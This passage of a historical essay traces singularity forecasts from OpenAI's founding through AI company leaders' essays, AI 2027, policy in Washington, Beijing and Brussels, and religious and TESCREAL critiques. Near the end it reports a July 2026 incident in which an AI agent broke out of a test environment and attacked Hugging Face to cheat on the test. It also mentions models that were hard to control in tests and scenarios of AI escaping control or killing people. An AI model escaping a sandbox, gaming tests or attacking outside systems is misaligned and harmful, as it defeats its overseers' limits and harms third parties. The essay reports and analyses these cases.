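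In an email to Musk that May, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Vinge had made much the same argument to the engineers in Ohio, telling them that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Bostrom had devoted part of his book to the danger of races to develop AI. Altman and Musk, two of his most influential readers, took his warning seriously but still started a competitor to Google.

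OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with promises of $1 billion from Musk, Altman, Thiel and others. It received only somewhat more than $130 million in donations, so the $30 million from Open Philanthropy was a substantial part of its charitable income. Karnofsky joined the board as part of that grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

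In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted such companies shut down, but other evidence supports his claims about DeepMind's funding and the spread of interest in AGI.

The singularity movement influenced who led two of the most ambitious AI laboratories and what they said they were for. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to AGI that benefits all of humanity and promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building it first. But the movement did not create the AI industry. Large companies would have invested heavily in neural networks without Thiel or Bostrom. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and Google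 hired all three the next year for commercial reasons.

The grants and friendships continued after OpenAI stopped being a pure nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested.

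## AI companies and governments as carriers of the forecast, 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could then judge machine intelligence by trying it. Vinge's audience in Ohio had only his argument and a hardware trend to judge by. By September 2026 OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users. Meanwhile the heads of the companies building these systems became the best-known forecasters of a singularity.

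### When the forecaster sells the machine

Good and Vinge gained little except attention from the dates they predicted, and neither could do much to make those predictions come true. The heads of AI companies make forecasts and also lead work that could fulfill them. They have seen models that the public hasn't, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also need investors to pay for the next ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a forecast is based on inside knowledge and how much is meant to attract money.

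In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "amazing things will be possible" if AI stayed on the path his company expected. He openly tied this forecast to his goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If investors believe such a forecast and pay for the computers, the forecast becomes more likely to come true. Chip companies had used Moore's law in much the same way, but that prediction did not belong to any single company.

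### Altman and Amodei describe the future

On 23 September 2024 Altman published a short essay, "The Intelligence Age", on his own website. Its main forecast was: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). He allowed that it might take longer (The Decoder, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*). Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035.

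Altman presented the date as good news, but Wheeler (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, repeated it as a warning in an opinion article three weeks later. He wrote that superintelligence might be "unleashed on humanity" and that people had less and less time to deal with the changes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He avoided the term AGI and described "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

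Amodei rejected the idea, which he labelled "the Singularity", that such machines would transform the world within days. He pointed out that cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and clinical trials take years. He guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speed-up from millions of very fast researchers, so he assumed that delays like these would keep most of their extra thinking from speeding up progress.

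Amodei was less confident about politics. He saw no strong reason for AI to favour democracy, and called the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". He therefore proposed that democracies form a coalition, secure the supply of advanced chips and keep those chips from rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, but share the benefits with countries that joined. If this worked, it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union dissolved. He admitted that the victory Fukuyama predicted had not happened the first time, and that trade had failed to liberalize China.

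In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman went further than either essay and declared that the change had begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In 1983 Vinge had compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole. Altman used the edge instead, which suits his argument because a traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon but can't go back.

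Altman expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes, even as ideas and energy became enormously abundant. He thought exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Altman used this point to reassure readers, though Modis had earlier raised it as an objection to Kurzweil. Altman's account largely contradicts Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity cannot be foreseen, because it predicts that people will still swim in lakes and will adapt to each new wonder.

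Altman also described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought new research supported Altman. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding program published in May 2025, repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and tools, raising its score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. It did not change its underlying language model, so Altman's word "larval" was roughly accurate.

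Readers disagreed about how candid the essay was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine, when in his view it would not be by default. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reported that nearly 600,000 people had read the essay, and summarized its thesis as AI being "all upside". That summary isn't quite fair, because Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that researchers still had to solve the alignment problem of making AI reliably do what people want. But he gave these dangers far less space than the benefits.

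Altman and Amodei both had a commercial reason to say that AI would soon be extremely powerful, but this did not determine whether they stressed the hope or the danger. Altman had warned about superhuman AI in 2015 but later became more optimistic. Amodei moved in the opposite direction, and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and doubted that human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

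### Barkett's reading of the two 2024 essays

Barkett compared "The Intelligence Age" with *Machines of Loving Grace* line by line and found four rhetorical moves in both:

- In "self-exemption", the writer criticizes prophets and then prophesies. Amodei wrote that he disliked company leaders who sound like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicted the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
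- "Teleological naturalization" makes a series of business decisions look like the course of history. Altman listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, with the Intelligence Age next in line. He reduced decades of disputed research to three words, "deep learning worked".
- In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a problem and at once explains why it will not matter much. Altman conceded that jobs would change, then observed that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
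- "Implicit indispensability" makes the company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, so the reader sees a problem for humanity and a technology that solves it.

Barkett thinks that if the essays were only marketing, two rivals with different reputations would have written less similar ones. He concludes that their shared position as leaders in a barely regulated technology leads them to this kind of vision. He concedes that imitation or common market pressures might explain part of the similarity.

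Barkett's description of Altman's essay is convincing, but his reading of Amodei is more strained. He argues that the limits Amodei places on what intelligence can do mainly make the predictions look carefully reasoned. But those limits are why Amodei expects tenfold progress rather than an instant transformation. Barkett also treats "eternal 1991" as a projection of permanent victory, although Amodei attached conditions to it. And he counts two mentions of Anthropic in an essay that has at least four, including one in the opening paragraph.

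Barkett also treats writers as prophets whether they ignore the risks or discuss them at length, so it is hard to see what an honest optimist could write that would count against his theory. He studied only two texts, did not compare them with those of a similar company that wrote differently and, as he acknowledges, has no evidence about readers.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Investors published forecasts too. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm had money in many AI companies when Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, called for "accelerationism", the deliberate speeding up of technology. He wanted to ensure "the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", which Kurzweil had presented as a pattern that had continued through wars and depressions. Andreessen made the law a goal that people have to work for and that opponents might therefore prevent.

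He listed his opponents' ideas as enemies, starting with "existential risk" and ending with "the limits of growth". He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". Yudkowsky had made a similar calculation about deaths from delay in 1996, before he changed his mind about the danger.

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes von Neumann, Hayek, Engelbart, Brand, Gilder, Kelly, Rossetto and Kurzweil. Andreessen was clearly claiming the Californian optimism of the 1990s for the AI industry. Von Neumann fits that optimism poorly, since he opened his essay on technology by announcing a crisis.

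Some readers welcomed the change of mood as much as the argument. The economics writer Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion post *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, praised it as "extropian enthusiasm" that might shake people out of "the gloomy 2010s". Andreessen soon became more active in politics, endorsing Donald Trump in July 2024. One of his firm's partners, Sriram Krishnan, became a White House adviser on AI. In 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation of AI.

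### Aschenbrenner and the race with China

Andreessen wanted government out of the way. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted it to take charge. He had worked on controlling superintelligent systems at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. On 4 June he published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. His political argument, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, goes roughly like this:

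1. Superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists, who could fit decades of military research into a few years.
2. A lead of a year or two would therefore become an overwhelming advantage, perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them.
3. China can compete, because it builds power stations quickly and can steal American research.
4. If the race is close, both sides will skip safety work for fear of losing.
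5. Democracies therefore need a "healthy lead", part of which they can spend on making the machines safe.

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. But for a two-year lead in AI to become a 20- to 30-year lead in weapons, research would have to run 10 to 15 times as fast as usual, and factories would have to keep up.

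He called hopes of a safety treaty "fanciful" because each government would fear that the other was about to break it. The fifth step creates the same fear, since a Chinese official who read the essay would learn that an influential American wanted the ability to disable China's nuclear forces, and would have a strong reason to race. Vinge had predicted such a race in 1993, but as a reason the singularity could not be stopped, not as a policy.

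Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a two-year lead over China. In December 2026 the best freely downloadable Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months, so the lead is much smaller than he hoped.

His warnings also served as an investment case. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted his background in effective altruism and his work as an AI investor, and Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the same thesis. An Aalborg University course page, which lists the chapter on China as required reading, says the fund later managed over $1.5 billion. Hanson had wanted forecasters to bet on their opinions, and Aschenbrenner's fund did this imperfectly, because shares in chip and power companies can rise on AI spending even if superintelligence never comes.

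### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, set out its forecast month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would plausibly follow, until they reached an ending. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played the roles of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers.

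In the story, AI systems match the best human programmers in March 2027 and are superintelligent by the end of the year. In one ending, the American company keeps racing with China, and the machines kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

The speed of progress in the forecast comes from an estimate of how much AI would accelerate AI research. The time for each step is how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, divided by the speed-up. If people would need four years and AI makes research ten times faster, the step takes about five months. The forecast puts the speed-up at about 25 times once there is a superhuman AI researcher.

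For the first milestone they partly extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Some of their runs assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. As in Yudkowsky's calculation of 1996, the doublings then add up to a finite time. If the first takes $d$ months, infinitely many take

$$d + 0.9d + 0.9^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1 - 0.9} = 10d$$

months. With a first doubling of four months, starting in April 2025, the formula reaches tasks of infinite length in August 2028, whether it starts from tasks of one minute or one day. A physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in June 2025 partly for this reason. The early date came largely from an assumption about the curve, as it had for von Foerster's group.

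Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their dates both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's own median had already moved back to 2028. In December 2025, a new model put fully automated coding about three years later than the old one had, and a review in early 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. They then moved the dates earlier, and in November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues were again forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

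Such large swings show how uncertain the dates are, but also that the forecasters were paying attention to results. Keeping the same date for twenty years does not show that attention, although the date may still be right.

### How the forecasts reached Washington

Officials took up the warnings first. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for new global institutions and told governments to take the developers' alarm seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as united.

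That November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines during the war. The United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI might cause "catastrophic" harm.

In Washington, the argument that the United States had to outcompete its rivals in AI soon gained more influence than warnings about the technology's dangers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI as its first recommendation. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, called for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the free world could win the race and survive it. Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* to her followers.

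Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government might pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He had taken from *AI 2027* the idea of a race with China, but not the warning that racing kills everyone.

Not everyone in the administration believed in rapid takeoff. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because several companies' models had remained close in ability and none had improved itself into a godlike machine. *Winning the Race*, the administration's AI plan published that July, dealt mostly with data centres, exports and deregulation.

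The forecasts added a deadline and a much larger prize to a rivalry between the United States and China that was already under way. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT was released and well before Aschenbrenner's essay.

By 2026 US AI policy had become less predictable. A June executive order set up voluntary government reviews of top models before release. Days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice, though not in name.

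### Beijing and Brussels

Chinese officials have mostly talked about AI in other terms. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and translators still disagree about which was meant. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is easier to interpret. It set targets for adoption, aiming to put new AI devices and software agents into more than 70% of key areas of the economy and society by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but gave no date for superintelligence.

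Some of the forecast's vocabulary has nonetheless appeared in China. A Chinese AI safety framework published in September 2024 listed the possibility that future AI might copy itself, seek power and escape control. Heads of Chinese companies, such as Alibaba's Eddie Wu, have spoken openly of building superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner had predicted that the Chinese state would recognize the importance of AGI and put everything into a race to build it. Beijing's published plans offered little support to American officials who treated that prediction as a description of what China was already doing.

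A better-documented case of borrowing occurred in Europe. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Scientists who asked her to withdraw the statement reported that the Commission, when asked for its evidence, had pointed to remarks by Altman, Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Commission had adopted a forecast from people who sell AI, and whom it regulates, without anyone testing it.

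Still, European law does not depend on that date. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of human control as one of several risks that companies must assess, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and restrict their models.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Some of these forecasts can now be checked.

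| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman: agents do "real cognitive work" in 2025 | Happened, especially in programming |
| Altman: AI finds "novel insights" in 2026 | Happened |
| Amodei: powerful AI as early as 2026 | Partly: superb at mathematics, uneven at research |
| Altman: robots do real-world tasks in 2027 | Open |
| Situational Awareness: AGI by about 2027 | Open |

In late 2025 Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 showed tiny glimmers of new science and that GPT-6 might "really do it" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He was right. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and with it two other central conjectures in analysis. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous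 open problem in mathematics. The same month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a decades-old problem about connecting networks cheaply, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes how Anthropic assigned AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

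They are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in August 2026 with *TASTE*, in which a model chooses the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Also in November, Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models reused old ideas, stopped at their first attempts and rated their own output above better human work.

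The difference makes sense because a computer can check a proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. But no quick test shows whether a research programme will be worth a year of effort.

It also matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of AI research $s$ times as fast as people, while the rest still runs at human speed. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

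$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does 80% of research work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole runs only 4.8 times as fast. To reach the 25-fold speedup in *AI 2027*, AI would have to do more than 96% of the work, however fast it was. AI's weak judgement could therefore hold back the intelligence explosion until it improves, and nobody knows how long that will take.

### Vinge's window

Vinge died in March 2024. He had written that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 looks far more reasonable now than it did for most of the years since. A machine that proves theorems mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century is superhuman at something people have long regarded as a test of intelligence. It came by the first of his four routes, computers that think for themselves, rather than the one he had hoped for, which was amplifying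 human intelligence.

But he forecast minds that surpass people generally, and a mind that can't tell a good research proposal from a bad one does not yet do that. He also expected the human era to end shortly after such minds appeared, and there is no sign of that in the economy. In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was an ordinary 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. At that rate output would double in about 16 years, whereas Hanson had told the Extropians that an economy doubling every two years would be startling.

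Four years is a long time at the current rate of improvement, so Vinge could easily be right about the date. His reasons would deserve less credit, because he relied on hardware overtaking the brain and allowed for a stall that did not happen.

### Public opinion and the 2026 elections

As the evidence for powerful AI strengthened, Americans became uneasy. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might threaten human survival. These answers show that people now take the danger seriously, but not that they expect a singularity by a particular date.

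In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and Europeans and North Americans were more nervous, although people in all these regions use much the same models.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. A voter could share all these complaints about a large industry without having heard of Good or Vinge. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article on the news site Transformer, concluded that the issue of AI had decided few contests outside some local ones, and that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly while those favouring AI safety had done well.

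The idea of runaway AI progress reached Congress. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, a power that would seem unnecessary to anyone who expected AI to level off by itself.

### Companies propose a speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass a limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman, who in 2015 had wanted to build such AI before Google did, now wanted the leading companies to wait for each other.

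OpenAI's suggested measure was perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability $p_i$ to each word that actually came next in a passage of $n$ words, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The measure is exact and takes little computation, and companies could apply it to models with very different purposes.

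Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. Companies first train a model to predict text, then improve it by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could make its model more powerful with more of the second kind of training, without changing its score. Redwood Research had already found in 2022 that even small language models predicted text better than people did, so by this measure AI passed human ability long before it could do anything alarming.

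Andreessen had argued in 2023 that executives who warn about AI want rules that protect them from new competitors. An agreement among the leading companies might well do that. But OpenAI had also acted against its own commercial interest. It stopped training its most capable models for eleven days that autumn after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in safety tests, and that decision is better evidence of what the company believes than an essay by its chief executive.

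### Evidence, mood and access

People who believe that AI is improving very quickly are now persuaded mostly by evidence. A sceptic in 2026 has to ignore results to dismiss Vinge's forecast, whereas a sceptic in 1993 did not. Computer-checked proofs, for example, are valid regardless of who paid for them or how hopeful their readers are.

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk responded to news of this and other advances by writing "We are in the Singularity". Altman had said much the same on a podcast, and expected the results to be "hugely positive". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that the models had pursued a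 task people gave them and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. None of the three disputed what happened, but they had different ideas of what a singularity is. Altman's gradual version is so broad that almost any new ability could count as a sign of it.

The public also cannot see most of the evidence on an intelligence explosion. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report of 24 November 2026, described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in tests. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, these companies will see it first, and everyone else will have to decide whether to believe their reports.

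NASA lent its name to Vinge's forecast without anyone there checking it. Today a few outsiders can check such forecasts by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some details.

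## Critics who read the forecast as religion, ideology or bad history

Until recently, critics had few results to check singularity forecasts against, so many studied the forecasters instead. They have compared the forecasts to a religion, traced them to an ideology and argued that they rest on a mistaken view of history.

### Noble and Geraci on religion

David Noble, a historian of technology, published *The Religion of Technology* in 1997, two years before Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He argued that Western inventors had been pursuing religious goals for about a thousand years, often without noticing. Early Christian thinkers mostly saw no connection between practical crafts and salvation. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena suggested that these crafts were among the powers Adam had before the Fall, so people could recover some of their lost likeness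 to God by practising them. Noble traced this idea from medieval monks through Francis Bacon and the early Royal Society to nuclear weapons, space travel, AI and genetic engineering.

Noble's most vivid evidence concerns space travel. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon in 1968, and Buzz Aldrin took communion on its surface the next year. For AI, Noble relied on what researchers such as Moravec had written about freeing the mind from the body, which Noble interpreted as the old Christian hope of an immortal soul. But people of many religions and of none want to avoid death, so Moravec could have come to the same wish without being influenced by Christian thinkers such as Eriugena.

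Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a closer comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a corrupt world. They expected God to end it soon and to give the faithful glorified bodies in a perfect new one. Geraci found the same elements in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil, who thought that slow, mortal bodies hold the mind back and that machines would soon let it live on in something better. An essay on the Social Science Research Council's website, which cites Geraci's earlier work, adds that in these stories upheaval must come before the new Eden.

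Geraci also studied how people benefit from telling these stories. He interviewed roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, and users of Second Life, an online world where people act through digital bodies. He concluded that popular books about immortal minds win prestige and funding for AI research. Porter (2020), in *Reflecting About “Mythical Pasts, Speculative Futures”*, quotes his view that "pop scientists" like Kurzweil matter, whether or not they are right, because they "frame public discussion of new sciences and technologies".

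There is good evidence that the forecast had prestige. *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller, and Porter lists CNN, *The Daily Show* and Oprah Winfrey's magazine among the outlets that covered it. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a whole issue to the singularity, although most of its contributors thought the future Kurzweil predicted was far off or impossible.

The claim about funding fits DeepMind much better than it fits Moravec. DeepMind's founders used a Singularity Summit to reach Peter Thiel, their first big investor. The US Navy was already paying for Moravec's robots, for practical reasons, when *Mind Children* came out.

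The logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made a narrower charge in 2012. They argued that neither logical proof nor past experience supported belief in the singularity, so believers relied on faith. They did not claim that it would never happen. Their charge was a fair description of some believers. Fisher and Severini recount that when a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." They also mention Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted anonymously online, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who failed to help create it. Commentators soon compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are infinite.

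But a prediction can have the shape of a religious story and still come true. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, "atomic bombs" destroy the great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world state, which fits the religious pattern of upheaval followed by a new Eden. The United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945, though no world state has followed.

Many forecasters, including Vinge and eventually Good, have not expected the singularity to bring paradise. If a wish to escape death shaped the forecasts, forecasters' predicted dates would be linked to their ages, but AI Impacts did not find such a link.

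The religious reading therefore explains part of the appeal of Kurzweil's version, and it gives good reason to doubt the promise of paradise more than the predictions about machines. It has little bearing on a forecast that extrapolates from measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

### Teilhard de Chardin and Julian Huxley

Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up in an evangelical family and studied at a Bible college before losing her faith. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes becoming absorbed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* some years later and realizing that it offered much of what she had given up, including the resurrection of the dead and the belief that history was moving toward a goal. Her account doesn't show how common this experience is, but it is better evidence of what draws a person to the forecast than a comparison of texts.

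O'Gieblyn also saw a possible forerunner of Kurzweil in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought that evolution was steadily producing more complex and more conscious beings. He believed that human thought already formed a layer around the earth, and that this layer would grow denser until all minds converged at an "Omega Point" and united with God. Kurzweil similarly describes evolution as increasing order until intelligence fills the universe.

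The link between Teilhard and transhumanism would run through Julian Huxley, a British biologist and Teilhard's friend. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book, and in 1957 he published the essay "Transhumanism". Fisher and Severini describe the historical link as only "possible", which seems right. The Extropians popularized the word three decades later, but they took their arguments mainly from Hayek, Drexler, Moravec and Vinge. The idea of acceleration towards a limit didn't depend on Teilhard either. He was still training for the priesthood when Henry Adams calculated that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

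Huxley was also a leading member of the British Eugenics Society and later its president. Because of this role, critics who care little about Teilhard have traced transhumanism to Huxley.

### Where the TESCREAL label came from

Like "The Californian Ideology", earlier critics of transhumanist ideology objected mainly to individualism. In Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles complained that transhumanists wrote about abolishing ageing without asking how it would affect population growth or who would support the old, and that they seldom discussed who could afford the technology. Her criticism was true of much Extropian writing but less fair to Bostrom, whom she quotes, since he thought governments should subsidize enhancements that benefit everyone.

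Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a much larger claim in an April 2024 paper about a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that they coined it because whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom, they had to list all the movements he was connected with, and the paper became unmanageable. Modern cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space and redesign the universe. The Rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

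The argument connecting these movements to eugenics goes roughly like this:

1. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. Some of them, including Huxley, hoped that people would eventually go beyond the present human species.
3. Genetic engineering later made it possible to imagine improving people within one generation, without controlling whole populations. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics and count modern transhumanism as part of it.
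4. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, money and hopes.
5. People in these movements began the race to build AGI, which continues the old project of creating a superior being and has kept many of the old prejudices.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sorts the critics' evidence into three kinds: writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, concludes on its own page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, classism and similar attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

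Some of the writings are ugly. In a 1990s email to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom (2023) apologized for it, and a later note on the same page quotes Oxford University's finding that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. The email shows what one member wrote when he was young, and perhaps what others on the list would tolerate, but it is very weak evidence about why a company builds AGI thirty years later.

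Gebru and Torres's history also leaves out the main source of the forecast. Good developed the idea of an intelligence explosion from wartime computing, theories of the brain and a definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge took the idea from him. Neither drew on Huxley or eugenics for it. Gebru and Torres have therefore identified an origin for the wish to create better beings, but not for the prediction that machines will design better machines.

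### Opponents in one family

The most common objection to the TESCREAL label is that it groups opponents together. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* gives the example of Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and Andreessen, who thinks that slowing it kills people. Brennan concedes that the two share assumptions that would surprise most outsiders, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. The label can therefore help a newcomer understand an argument in Silicon Valley, but it misleads when a critic assumes that anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

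Torres's answer, given at the Truthdig event, is that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine the same future of digital minds spreading through space and differ mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. This grouping is reasonable as a description of the future they hope for, but poor as a description of what they want governments to do. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On the most important policy question, Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

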